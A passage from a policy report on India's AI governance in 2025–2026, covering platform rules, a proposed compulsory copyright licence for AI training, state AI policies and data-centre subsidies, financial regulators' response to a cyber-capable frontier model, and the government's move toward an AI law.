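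The same package would extend government oversight of online news to ordinary users who post about current affairs. An interdepartmental committee, which now hears complaints about publishers, could also take up any matter the ministry referred to it. ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms’ compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026) reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation called the power over advisories "sweeping".

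In *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026), MeitY promised not to disclose any submission to anyone "at any stage", so that people could comment freely. This will make it hard to tell who influences the result. There is no sign that MeitY has brought the rule on advisories into force.

By November the government was considering a change to safe harbour itself. Platforms could become liable for content that their algorithms promote, and users could get deepfakes and intimate images removed faster, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). Parliament would have to amend the IT Act to narrow section 79 this way.

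### A compulsory licence for AI training

A different part of the government, the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), handles copyright. In April 2025 the department formed a committee on AI and copyright, which published the first part of a working paper on 8 December, according to Ikigai Law's *Exploring The DPIIT's Working Paper On Generative AI And Copyright* (2025).

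A developer has to copy books, articles and pictures to train a model on them, and copying normally requires the owner's permission. The news agency ANI and an association of news publishers have sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court for using their work, and OpenAI denies infringement.

Technology companies wanted India to adopt a text-and-data-mining exception, which would let them copy works for computer analysis without permission or payment. Publishers preferred voluntary licences, which would let them refuse or set their own price. The committee rejected both and recommended a compulsory licence under the slogan "One Nation, One License, One Payment" (IP Helpdesk, *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing*, 2025).

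Under the licence, a developer could train on any work it had lawful access to, and the owner could not refuse. The developer would owe royalties only once it made money from the model. The government would set the rate, which either side could challenge in court. A new body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect and distribute the royalties. Storyboard18's *DPIIT releases working paper on copyright and AI, proposes hybrid licensing model* adds that creators would get equal treatment whether or not they belonged to an existing collecting society.

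Suppose a company in Bengaluru copied ten million pages to train its chatbot, including a blog post about diabetes by a woman named Meera. The data protection law wouldn't help her because she published the post herself, but she would own the copyright in it. If the government set the royalty at 1% of revenue and the company earned Rs 100 crore from the chatbot, it would owe Rs 1 crore, or ten million rupees. Meera would get one rupee if the collective divided this equally among the pages.

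A newspaper with a million articles in the dataset would get a million rupees, enough to be worth collecting. For individuals, the royalty matters much less than losing the right to refuse the use of their work. Storyboard18's *India's AI copyright gamble* reports warnings about this forced participation and fears that the scheme would distort the market.

Nasscom, the software industry body, had one seat on the committee and dissented. It called compulsory royalties a "tax on innovation", LexisNexis reports. It wanted developers to be free to mine anything openly available without a paywall, while owners could "reserve" their work from mining. The committee replied that small creators might not have the means to enforce such a reservation. It also thought an exception for mining would leave them with little control or compensation, according to BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket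 copyright license and royalties for GenAI training*.

The committee is right that Meera could not check whether a company had respected her wishes, but the difficulty of enforcing a right is a strange reason to abolish it. BananaIP's *Gen AI, Copyrights, and Hybrid Licensing in India* suggests combining a clear exception for AI training with a statutory right for authors, which might be simpler to run.

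The best argument for the licence is that it would remove most of a start-up's legal risk, which might appeal to Nasscom's smaller members. OpenAI can afford to negotiate with large publishers or fight them in court for years, but a start-up can't do either. With the proposed licence, a start-up would get permission automatically and pay only after it had customers. The benefit to start-ups may be why MeitY, which was paying Indian start-ups to train models, supported the proposal.

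The licence would require Parliament to amend the Copyright Act, and the working paper does not seem to have led to a bill. Until Parliament does so, the legal position of companies that train models in India depends on how the Delhi High Court interprets the existing law.

### When companies got their way

Companies won changes to the labelling rules that the government had little reason to oppose. A small label warns viewers almost as well as one that covers a tenth of the screen, and officials had no need to regulate ordinary photographs, such as pictures of food. Companies lost on removal deadlines because giving platforms 36 hours to consider a notice would make the home ministry and the police wait, and those officials have more influence inside the government than Google does.

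On copyright, other businesses opposed the technology companies. Publishers, like software firms, employ Indians and have access to ministers, and in this case MeitY did not side with Nasscom. The defeat is provisional because companies that failed to persuade a committee can still lobby the cabinet and Parliament. They only need to block a bill, which is usually easier than getting one passed.

India has been most willing to write binding rules for AI where private companies would do most of the enforcement. The state's limited capacity may explain this better than its wish for investment, which did not prevent either measure. Social networks have to build the detection software and hire the moderators, and a royalty collective could pay its staff out of what it collects. The state needs only enough officials to send notices and set a rate. To check whether a frontier model is safe before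 its release, by contrast, the government would need its own experts and would have to reach its own judgment.

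## What the states have done, and how federal politics matters

India's 28 states run most of the country's police forces, public hospitals and government schools, so they often decide whether officials use AI on citizens. Several have written AI policies since 2020, but none seems to have passed a general law on AI. They have put much more effort into attracting AI companies than into regulating them. There is little evidence that the states caused any of the Union government's reversals.

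### What the Constitution lets a state do

The Seventh Schedule of the Constitution sorts subjects into three lists. Parliament legislates on the Union List, which includes defence, banking and copyright. The states legislate on the State List, which includes police, public order, public health and farming. Both can legislate on the Concurrent List, which includes criminal law, labour and education. Apurv Kumar Mishra, a consultant to the prime minister's economic advisers, writes that power is divided partly "to achieve unity on subjects of national interest" (*Enumeration of Legislative Powers in India*, 2023).

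AI is not on any of the Constitution's three lists of legislative subjects. Parliament can legislate on anything the lists leave out, and the Union List also gives it power over telecommunications, broadcasting and similar forms of communication. A rule about what an online chatbot may tell the public would therefore almost certainly be a matter for Parliament.

If a state law conflicts with a Union law on a concurrent subject, the Union law generally prevails. The state law can remain in force if the President assents to it, but the President acts on the Union cabinet's advice, and Parliament can override it later.

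States have considerable power over the uses of AI but hardly any over the models themselves, because courts look at what a law is really about and tolerate side effects on other subjects. Kerala could probably require a doctor to check every scan read by a hospital's AI, because that would be a law about health care even if the software came from California. It could not require OpenAI to get a permit before offering ChatGPT to people in Kerala.

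A state does not need a statute to control its own officials. It can order its departments to buy only certain kinds of AI and put the same conditions in its contracts.

### Tamil Nadu's scorecard

Tamil Nadu issued an order on AI on 18 September 2020, five months before NITI Aayog published its principles for responsible AI. The Government of Tamil Nadu's *Tamil Nadu Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy 2020* (2020) covers state departments, bodies that the state controls or funds, and its joint ventures, but not other private companies.

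Before buying an AI system, a department is supposed to consult a technology centre in the state's e-governance agency and score the system on seven criteria. These are diversity, equity, ethics, privacy, protection against misuse, ease of auditing, and how well the system works in different places and social groups. At first each score would be one or zero, but the agency hoped to develop standard tests and a scale from zero to ten.

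The health department, for example, might want software that detects eye disease in photographs. If the developer trained it only on photographs of patients at expensive hospitals in Chennai, the software might score one for privacy but zero for working across social groups, and the department could refuse to buy it. Officials may ignore criteria that don't matter for a particular use, and the policy gives the example of diversity in a system that identifies pests.

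The policy suggests updating the scores at least every six months, since a system that keeps learning can change after the state has bought it. The government can also recall software that no longer meets its standards. A committee under the state's top civil servant monitors compliance.

An official could apply this scorecard more easily than a principle such as social harmony. But a score of one or zero leaves out a lot of detail, and the centre that advises departments on buying AI also develops AI for them. Tamil Nadu did recognise the problem, writing that government has "twin but conflicting roles" as a user and a regulator of AI. It is unclear how many systems departments have scored, or whether they have rejected any.

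### More plans than rules

Most later state policies aim to spread AI. *AI Powered Telangana* (2024), the Telangana government's strategy, aims to make the state a global leader in AI innovation. Maharashtra's cabinet approved a policy in 2026 to increase the use of AI in industry, government and public services, according to *States Weekly* (2026), a digest from the American think tank CSIS. Goa's government has published a draft policy, *Goa Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2026* (2026).

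State AI budgets can be small. The Government of Tamil Nadu (2024) planned to spend Rs 13.93 crore over two years on its AI Mission, about a seventh of what the IndiaAI Mission agreed to pay towards computing for one start-up, Sarvam.

After state elections in spring 2026, new governments in Kerala and then Tamil Nadu appointed ministers for AI, as The Week's *After Kerala, Tamil Nadu also gets minister of AI* (2026) reports. Tamil Nadu added AI to the existing IT portfolio. The winning party's manifesto there had promised "AI innovation hubs" to support 1,000 start-ups. In October, Kerala added AI to the name of its IT department, as Mathrubhumi's *Kerala IT Department Renamed to Include AI and Future Technologies* (2026) reports.

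Kerala has shown more interest in limiting AI than most states. In July 2025 its High Court prohibited district courts from using AI to reach findings or judgments, according to Storyboard18. The rule binds those courts, but it came from the High Court, not the state government. Nath reports in the newspaper Metro Vaartha that the state's AI minister has also promised to intervene if AI causes mass layoffs at IT companies.

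Some of Kerala's other ideas depend on the Union. In September 2026 its chief minister called for changes to laws to strengthen copyright and deal with AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Kerala CM Seeks Legal Changes To Tackle Piracy, AI Challenges* (2026), but only Parliament can amend copyright law. Kerala's IT policy of February 2026 promised a state law on data privacy, Kerala Kaumudi reports, but the DPDP Act overrides any law that conflicts with it.

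Kerala also wants to earn money from data. Kerala Kaumudi's *Kerala unveils draft data policy* (2026) describes a plan to let departments sell anonymised data to companies but ban the sale of raw personal data. Critics quickly objected that anonymised data is not always safe (South First's *Kerala’s AI-driven governance and data policy spark privacy concerns* (2026)). A health record without a name can still identify someone if it describes a 94-year-old woman with a rare disease in a small village.

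The table groups the main measures by legal form. The first three bills would cover some AI-generated posts, though none of the bills is mainly about AI.

| Measure | Legal form | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil Nadu's AI ethics policy, 2020 | Purchasing rules for state bodies | Issued by government order |
| Telangana's AI strategy, 2024 | Plan | Published |
| Kerala High Court's AI policy, 2025 | Rules for district courts | Issued |
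| Maharashtra's AI policy, 2026 | Policy | Approved by the cabinet |
| Kerala's data policy, 2026 | Policy | Draft |
| Karnataka's misinformation bill, 2025 | Bill | Preliminary draft |
| Karnataka's hate speech bill, 2025 | Bill | Passed by the legislature, then reserved for the President |
| Telangana's hate speech bill, 2026 | Bill | With a committee of the legislature |
| Karnataka's AI university bill, 2026 | Bill | Approved by the cabinet |

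### How the Union stopped Karnataka's bill

Karnataka, which Congress, the largest opposition party in Parliament, governs, has tried to regulate online content through state law. In December 2025 its legislature passed a hate speech bill that would punish a first offence with one to seven years in prison and let a state official order platforms to remove material. The bill would cover a deepfake of a politician insulting a religious group, for example, if its maker intended to stir up hatred.

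Shobha Karandlaje, a junior minister in the Union government, called Karnataka's hate speech bill "vague, overbroad, and susceptible to misuse". She urged the state's governor, whom the Union appoints, to withhold assent and send the bill to the President, according to The Week's *Shobha Karandlaje urges Governor to withhold assent to Karnataka hate speech bill* (2025). The governor reserved the bill for the President. In May 2026 the Union home ministry said that existing law was adequate and the bill might not be necessary, according to Telangana Today's *Centre questions need for Karnataka hate speech Bill, cites existing laws* (2026).

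There were good reasons to object, though party rivalry may explain some of this. In *The Telangana Hate Speech and Hate Crimes (Prevention) Bill, 2026*, PRS Legislative Research examines a nearly identical bill and doubts that a state can give its officials power to remove online content, because communications are a Union subject. The President's assent could not solve this, since it helps only when a state law conflicts with Union law on a concurrent subject. PRS also notes that the bill contains no procedural safeguards for removals.

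Tamil Nadu's 2022 law on online games offers a more modest solution. It lets a state authority recommend that the state government ask the Union to block a site. Another state could copy this procedure in a law on harmful AI services, but the Union would still decide whether to block a service.

### Facial recognition and the police

States have more freedom over police use of facial recognition because they run their own police forces. Tamil Nadu warned in its 2020 policy that a system for catching dangerous criminals "can be easily tweaked for unscrupulous use".

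Suppose the police in Chennai connect the cameras at a bus station to a list of 500 wanted robbers, and an officer then adds photographs of 200 trade union organisers. The police can now track where the organisers travel without any change to the software.

Tamil Nadu proposed a tamper-proof record of every change to the database and who authorised it. This would help a judge investigating afterwards, but would do much less to stop a change that a senior officer had approved. The policy also said that AI for law enforcement should avoid "social profiling".

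A state could go further without the Union's permission. It could order its police not to use facial recognition at protests, or to get a senior official's written approval for each search. A state statute would need more care because criminal procedure is a concurrent subject, but a limit on how the state's own officers use cameras would probably survive a legal challenge.

National law offers citizens little protection here because the DPDP Act's consent rules will not apply to criminal investigations. Much therefore depends on state governments, but they have little incentive to restrict a tool their own police want, whichever party is in power.

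### The competition for data centres

States compete hard for data centres, and the best-documented case is Google's project around Visakhapatnam in Andhra Pradesh. In October 2025 the state cabinet approved a package for Raiden Infotech, a Google company, worth up to Rs 22,002 crore (about $2.5 billion). The Week's *Google’s Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025) sets out the main terms:

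- 25% off the price of 480 acres of land, and no stamp duty or registration charges.
- A subsidy of 10% on plant and machinery for ten years.
- A refund of the state's share of sales tax on construction, up to Rs 2,245 crore.
- One rupee off each unit of electricity for up to 15 years, worth at most Rs 4,800 crore.

The package equals a quarter of the Rs 87,520 crore investment in the state's order. Google later raised its planned investment from $10 billion to $15 billion, which lowers the package's share to about a sixth.

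The limit on the electricity discount may matter more than its 15-year term. A data centre that used 1,000 megawatts constantly would consume about 8.8 billion units a year, so the discount would reach the limit in about five and a half years. The three sites might need 2,091 megawatts in total, according to Outlook Business' *Google to Invest $10 Bn in Building 1 GW Data-Centre Cluster*. If they used that much constantly, the discount would last less than three years.

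Other companies will benefit too. Raiden asked for its partners to share the incentives, and in December the state let the land go to a company in the Adani Group, Google's Indian partner (Outlook Business, *Andhra Govt Allots 480 Acres for Adani-Google AI Data Centre in Visakhapatnam*, 2025).

An Andhra Pradesh official called these benefits standard. The comparison in The News Minute's *Inside the subsidies for Google’s Vizag data centre amid Andhra-Karnataka spar* suggests they are unusually generous, mainly because of the amount of land and the tax refund.

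| State | Help with land | Help with electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh (Google's terms) | 25% off 480 acres | Re 1 off per unit for up to 15 years, and no electricity duty |
| Karnataka | 10% off up to 10 acres, outside Bengaluru | No electricity duty for 5 years |
| Tamil Nadu | 50% off up to 10 acres, with conditions | Full subsidy of electricity duty for 5 years |
| Uttar Pradesh | 25–50% off, up to Rs 75 crore | No electricity duty for 10 years |
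| Maharashtra | Not reported | Re 1 off per unit for 5 years, and no electricity duty |

Karnataka's IT minister, Priyank Kharge, asked whether any state could afford the deal and pointed to Andhra Pradesh's growing debts. His counterpart in Andhra Pradesh, Nara Lokesh, replied that "some neighbours are already feeling the burn".

Karnataka has since increased its efforts. In July 2026 its chief minister, D.K. Shivakumar, said the state was considering green data centres and hinted that Google might take part (Rao, *Google launches new AI initiatives as Karnataka pushes for green data centres*, 2026). The state also announced an "AI City" near Bengaluru, which would cover 7,481 acres and cost Rs 18,104 crore (Arshad, *The 'Kerala Model' in the Age of AI*, 2026). In August Shivakumar discussed training, fraud prevention and exam security with the American AI company Anthropic (*Karnataka-Anthropic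 AI Collaboration*, 2026). By December his cabinet had approved the bill for an AI university, to be funded partly by companies and donors (Hindustan Times, *Karnataka Cabinet approves bills to protect Kannada identity, establish AI varsity*, 2026).

States have few AI safety rules they could weaken to win these projects, so they compete by offering land, electricity and tax refunds. The immediate risk is therefore to their budgets rather than to AI safety.

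### Whether state politics changed national policy

The ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) lost its own majority in the 2024 general election and has since depended on allies, including the Telugu Desam Party (TDP), which governs Andhra Pradesh. Google's Visakhapatnam project is an obvious place to look for any influence these allies had on AI policy. Kharge suggested that the TDP's alliance with the BJP had given its state an advantage, citing Union money for the new state capital, Amaravati. But most of that money came as loans from bodies such as the World Bank, and Andhra Pradesh officials denied that the Union had offered the Google project anything extra.

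The Union's tax holiday of February 2026 helped the project. The TDP may have lobbied for it, but the holiday applies to data centres in every state, and the Union had its own reasons to want foreign investment. The holiday also has nothing to do with whether India needs an AI law.

Another ally did ask for stricter rules. In December 2025 Shrikant Shinde of the Shiv Sena, a party based in Maharashtra, introduced a bill to require consent from anyone depicted in a deepfake, according to Telangana Today's *Bill to regulate deepfakes tabled in Lok Sabha* (2025). He introduced it as an individual MP, and Parliament almost never passes such bills. MeitY had already published its draft labelling rules, and it did not add a general consent requirement to the final version.

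Opposition-run states seem to have had no more influence. Online gaming shows how they might have influenced AI policy. Tamil Nadu and other states passed their own laws on online games, and in 2025 Parliament passed a national one. Law and Other Things' *Federalism in the Platform Age* argues that the Union used the internet as a pretext to regulate subjects that belong to the states. The states had passed no comparable set of AI laws for Parliament to replace.

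The nearest equivalent is Karnataka's draft misinformation bill of 2025, which defined fake news to include "manipulated or altered media", according to Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *An Analysis of the Karnataka Fake News Bill*. ThePrint's *Karnataka’s fake news bill won’t survive a court challenge* notes that it would also have removed social networks' safe harbour. MeitY probably didn't propose its labelling rules later that year to get ahead of Karnataka, since it had been sending platforms letters about deepfakes since 2023, and Kharge himself described the state's bill as preliminary, BOOM reports.

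There is also little evidence that state elections influenced AI policy. MeitY set up its AI Governance and Economic Group on 13 April 2026, the month that Tamil Nadu and West Bengal voted (IAPP). The group's work on jobs and coordination had no obvious connection with either campaign, and no state government has a seat on it.

The clearest change in the Union's position came after those elections. According to IAPP, Vaishnaw said on 11 June that India needed a new AI law because technology had changed since Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000. Kerala and Tamil Nadu had appointed their AI ministers weeks earlier, but neither state had proposed a law that would force the Union to act.

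State politicians may have reasons to avoid strict rules. Sarkar and Sundaram, in *Making of a Digital Hero*, argue that AI and social media reshaped Tamil Nadu's 2026 election, which brought a new party to power. A party that has benefited from these tools is unlikely to lead efforts to restrict them.

Federalism has more effect after the Union makes a rule. State police can already send removal instructions to platforms under the IT Rules, as Oxford Human Rights Hub's *An International Human Rights Law Critique of Karnataka’s Hate Speech Bill* notes. A deepfake victim therefore depends on her local police knowing how to send these instructions, and she might wait much longer in one state than in another under the same national rule.

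This arrangement also gives opposition-run states a reason to accept the Union's powers over platforms, since their own police can use the rules against a deepfake of their chief minister. A national law on AI fraud or fake images would depend on the same local officers, unlike a law requiring a few large developers to test their models.

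## From the New Delhi summit to a promised AI law, 2026

In February 2026, when India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the Union government still maintained that existing laws were enough to regulate AI. Indian regulators spent that spring warning banks about an American company's new model, which was unusually good at finding ways to break into computers. By July, Union government officials were preparing to draft an AI law. In October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, but it had not appeared by 6 December.

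### The summit and the parliamentary committee

Ministers used the summit largely to attract money and promote the spread of AI. Vaishnaw put the investment commitments at $250 billion. Modi presented a framework called M.A.N.A.V., which he presented again in Paris in June with the message that "for India, AI means all inclusive", according to IAPP. Ministries followed up with about 762 suggestions for using AI in their own work, but neither these nor the summit announcements concerned the dangers of frontier models.

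But Vaishnaw did tell the summit that India had to create "a new legal framework for cybersecurity", a subject that later became important (Deccan Herald, *Govt mulling to create new legal framework to handle cyber security challenges*, 2026). He was talking about cyber threats in general and did not propose an AI law.

On 30 March the parliamentary committee that oversees MeitY went further and asked the government to explore "comprehensive legislation" to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Toppo (2026), in *Impact of Emergence of AI and Related Issues*. It listed the risks as deepfakes, cyber threats, surveillance and financial fraud. It also suggested looking at age limits for some platforms, and noted that the government was still writing the Digital India Act, nearly three years after Chandrasekhar had promised a draft.

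The committee of MPs only asked the government to "explore" an AI law, and its advice is not binding. But it made the request before the model that alarmed the banks became an issue in India.

### How regulators responded to Claude Mythos

That model was Claude Mythos, which the American company Anthropic had not released to the public. It could reportedly find vulnerabilities across operating systems and web browsers (Outlook Business, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In*, 2026).

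A vulnerability is a mistake in software that can let an intruder in. Suppose a bank in Surat needs three weeks to test and install a fix for its payment software. That delay might be tolerable if criminals needed two months to work out how to exploit the mistake. If an AI model could find a way overnight, the bank would be exposed for almost the whole three weeks.

In April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and Vaishnaw met bankers, the Reserve Bank, CERT-In and the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's main retail payment systems. The OECD's *Indian Government Urges Banks to Prepare for AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) records that nobody had yet attacked an Indian bank with such a model. The ministers wanted banks to share information about threats as they happened. They asked the Indian Banks' Association to set up a joint response, according to PTC News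 (2026).

The regulators then moved quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Body | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April | CERT-In | "High-severity" advisory on frontier models |
| 27 April | Reserve Bank | Advisory to commercial banks |
| Early May | SEBI | Task force and advisory to the firms it regulates |
| 1 June | Reserve Bank | Advisory to payment companies that are not banks |
| 24 June | Reserve Bank | Draft guidance on the risks of models, including AI models bought from others |
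| 30 June | Reserve Bank | Deadline for banks to report gaps in their defences |

CERT-In warned that frontier models could find vulnerabilities, write programs to exploit them and run multi-stage attacks with little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). SEBI told the firms it supervises to carry out regular security audits, according to Business Today's *Here's what DFS Secretary Nagaraju says about banks' preparedness* (2026).

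The Reserve Bank covered both attacks on banks and banks' own use of AI. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards* (2026) covers topics such as keeping logs that investigators can use later, controlling AI agents with privileged access to a bank's systems, and managing the risks of AI bought from suppliers.

The June deadline had more force than the advisories. Each bank had to compare its defences with the threat from frontier AI and send the Reserve Bank a board-approved list of the gaps. Directors who had approved the list would find it hard to claim later that they had not known about the weaknesses.

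This is good evidence for the Governance Guidelines' argument that existing regulators can deal with AI in their own industries. The Reserve Bank had its own powers and supervisors, and within about two months of the ministers' meeting it had given banks a task and a deadline. MeitY, which had no comparable power over AI developers, was still discussing whether to write a law.

However, all these measures applied to the institutions that a hacker might attack, and none required anything of Anthropic. A bank could fix its software faster, but no Indian regulator could decide what tests a model like Mythos should pass or who could use it.

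IBM's 2026 survey of data breaches classified 26% of malicious breaches in India as AI-generated, IAPP reports. But AI also helps defenders. The average breach cost Rs 21.3 crore at organisations that extensively used AI and automation in security, and Rs 31.6 crore at those that did not. Organisations that buy such tools are probably better run in other ways too, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the figures suggest that a rule keeping strong models out of India could hurt the banks it was meant to protect.

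### From the June interview to the start of drafting

Three days after CERT-In's warning, officials told reporters that the new AI Governance and Economic Group was likely to push for a single legal framework for AI companies. Aryan reported that it would cover developers of large and small language models and set limits their products must not cross. One official said the companies "must be held accountable and comply with domestic laws".

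Vaishnaw took this position publicly in June, when he said in an interview with the Press Trust of India, a news agency, that there was "a requirement for a new law" because the IT Act dated from 2000. He said the ministry was discussing it with industry and wanted innovation to continue "while our citizens remain safe". IAPP dates the interview to 11 June, but it must have been slightly earlier, because exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026) quoted it on 10 June.

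The news site MediaNama called this a reversal of Vaishnaw's 2023 reply to Parliament (Azdhan, 2026, *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law*). That is true, but he had abandoned that position within six weeks of the reply. In December 2024 he told the Lok Sabha that he was "open to the idea" of an AI law if there was "a lot of consensus" (NDTV, *Government Open To New Law On AI Regulation*).

On 19 December 2025, the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, that India did not need a single AI law covering all sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Vaishnaw said the opposite less than six months later.

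Krishnan confirmed the change on 3 July, when he said on the sidelines of a Confederation of Indian Industry cybersecurity event that the time had probably come for separate legislation. He said existing law had dealt with the first worries about AI, such as deepfakes, but new threats might need a new law (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 9 July he said MeitY would start consulting interested groups and drafting the law.

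Later that month, Jitin Prasada told MPs much less about the government's plans than reporters had heard at a trade event. Answering Manish Tewari's question about chatbots, he called the IT Act technology-neutral. MeitY had described the Act the same way when it saw no need for an AI law.

### The consultation paper

On 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days. He said it would form the basis for regulation and listed safety, deepfakes, skills and inclusion among its subjects. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026) also lists the psychological risks of AI as a subject.

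His wording suggests that officials had not got very far. "I will request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper," he said, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He would hardly have needed to request a paper that was nearly finished. In July Krishnan had said that designing the rules would "take some time".

On 23 October Vaishnaw told the NDTV World Summit that the risks of AI now justified a law and further regulation. He was vaguer than before about the paper's deadline, saying only that it would come in the coming weeks, and EconoTimes noted that he gave no date. Mathrubhumi reported that the government was preparing to start consultations in the coming weeks.

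On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that the paper was delayed and that MeitY had cited developments in advanced AI models. It also linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

That announcement came four weeks after MeitY missed its deadline, so it can't explain the initial delay, but it could explain why the ministry did not publish the paper in December. A paper written in October might have discussed models that find mistakes in a bank's software. A paper published in December would also have had to consider models that weaken the mathematics behind the bank's secure connections.

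But a consultation paper is meant for questions that officials have not answered yet, so it does not need to be up to date on every model. If MeitY delays the paper for each important advance, it may never publish, because the advances are unlikely to stop.

The law could avoid much of this problem if Parliament required developers to test their most capable models and report serious incidents, but let a regulator decide by rule which models and tests are covered. The IT Act already works this way. But the ministry could also change those rules quickly for bad reasons.

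### Why the government changed its position

Mythos is the best explanation for the timing. In December 2025 the government saw no need for a general AI law. In April Mythos alarmed the finance ministry and the Reserve Bank, and later that month officials were talking about a legal framework. When Krishnan explained the change in July, he discussed AI and cybersecurity together, though he was speaking at a cybersecurity event, where the subject was hard to avoid.

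Vaishnaw instead cited the age of the IT Act. The Act was already old in December, so its age can't explain why he changed his mind by June. EconoTimes noted that even in October he did not say what prompted the change.

There is also some evidence that the government was moving toward legislation before Mythos. In February, Vaishnaw wanted new cybersecurity law, and in March the parliamentary committee recommended looking at AI legislation. Mythos may have hastened a change that would have come anyway, perhaps as part of the long-delayed Digital India Act.

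Other famous models had not had this effect. Vaishnaw ruled out a law four months after ChatGPT appeared, and models continued to improve throughout 2025 while the Guidelines committee was deciding that India didn't need a law. Mythos may have had a different effect because its threat to the banks immediately concerned the finance minister and the Reserve Bank, who have more influence in Delhi than most critics of AI. Concerns about ChatGPT were spread across lost jobs, copyright and false information, and no single powerful institution had to deal with all of them. This explanation is an inference, since the government has not published its discussions.

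The United States also made the change easier. In July Krishnan said the "loudest voice" against regulating AI had been American, "but today they're regulating access to certain frontier models", as quoted in Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). India had reason to fear that strict AI rules would complicate trade talks with Washington. American negotiators would find it harder to object to Indian rules on powerful models if their own government had some. Sam Altman's appeal for regulation had been similarly useful to Indian ministers in 2023.

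Deepfakes were the most visible AI problem in India and continued to embarrass politicians. On 1 July the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts about the MP Raghav Chadha. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to take down material that falsely linked Union minister Nitin Gadkari and his family to wrongdoing over ethanol in fuel. The judges asked why platforms could not remove obvious abuse without making victims go to court.

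In October Vaishnaw called deepfakes a nuisance that could cause huge problems. But the government had made binding rules about them only eight months earlier, and Krishnan himself said that existing law had been adequate. Concern about deepfakes therefore helps explain how ministers present the proposed law to the public more than why they decided to have one.

In the July and August session, three MPs put forward their own bills on children's safety online. Baijayant Panda proposed that children under 13 should need a parent's permission to open social media or gaming accounts. Tewari wanted platforms to design their services to reduce risks to children, and Kartikeya Sharma wanted to restrict young people's use of social media at night. IAPP did not expect Parliament to take up any of the bills. They suggest that MPs from different parties thought parents were worried about the internet,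 but they are weak evidence that the public wanted a law on AI models.

Companies probably didn't cause the change either, since industry representatives had shown no support for a separate AI law in 2024. Companies may have much more influence over the law's contents, because Vaishnaw was already discussing it with them in June, months before he promised to consult the public. In October he said that "a bulk of these regulations will have to be undertaken by the industry", according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026).

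### What the law might contain

The government has not published a draft, and officials have described the law only in general terms. Krishnan wants "a well-calibrated set of rules" with safeguards that AI platforms must follow. According to Prokerala, India does not intend to copy either the European Union's comprehensive AI Act or the lighter approach the United States took at first. Vaishnaw prefers the "techno-legal" approach of the Guidelines.

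Jeet Pattanaik's *From Guidelines to Law* (2026), published in the journal Review of Democracy, makes the most detailed recent argument. Pattanaik wants India to borrow the risk-based design of the European Act, learn from Europe's mistakes and build on its own digital public infrastructure.

#### Risk tiers

A risk-based law would set stricter rules for more dangerous uses of AI, a principle that NITI Aayog recommended in 2021. The idea is popular because it spares most small companies.

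A list of high-risk uses doesn't deal well with a model like Mythos, which has no single use. One customer might ask it to check a hospital's software for mistakes, and another might ask it to break into that software. The European Act therefore has separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. If Mythos is the main reason India wants a law, India needs duties like these more than a list of high-risk uses. The officials quoted in April seemed to agree, because they wanted to cover the companies that develop language models as well as those that use them.

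#### A regulator

The government has not said who would enforce the law. In 2023 TRAI proposed an independent statutory authority, but MeitY has since built institutions centred on the ministry.

Pattanaik objects that India's AI rules come from a single ministry without a vote in Parliament, which makes them "easy to issue and just as easy to reverse", and cites the permission requirement of March 2024 as an example. A new statute would only partly answer this objection. If Parliament passed a short law and left the details to MeitY, the ministry could still change the rules every few months. A separate regulator that had to consult the public and give reasons would make sudden reversals less likely, but it would also respond more slowly to another development like Mythos.

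Vaishnaw's remarks point towards self-regulation by industry instead. This could work for labels and complaint procedures, where outsiders can check the results. It would be a poor way to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because the company making the decision would lose money by withholding the model.

#### Liability

Officials want companies to be accountable but haven't said for what. This is hardest to decide when a criminal uses a developer's model to harm someone else. Suppose a thief uses an American model to break into a bank in Surat. The developer knew the model could do this and released it with a filter, which the thief got around in an afternoon. The bank had also ignored a security update for two months.

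The graded liability proposed in the Guidelines would divide responsibility according to what each party did, but an Indian court would have little to help it decide whether the filter was good enough. A law could, for example, require a developer to test its filters against skilled attackers and fix the weaknesses they find. The bank's lawyers could then ask for the test results. This duty would partly meet the Internet Freedom Foundation's 2025 request.

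The AI law may not cover copyright, because the industry department is responsible for it. On 24 July the Delhi High Court denied the news agency ANI temporary relief against OpenAI. It provisionally found that storing ANI's reports to train models fell within the Copyright Act's fair dealing exception, according to IAPP. While that finding stands, AI developers have less reason to accept the compulsory royalties proposed in 2025.

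#### Duties on the state

Above all, Pattanaik wants the law to bind the government as well as business. He begins with a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice. Telangana's welfare software, Samagra Vedika, had wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a man of a similar name who owned a car. Officials accepted the match, and no law required them to check it. She was one of thousands whose families had to prove they were poor enough to qualify for subsidised food.

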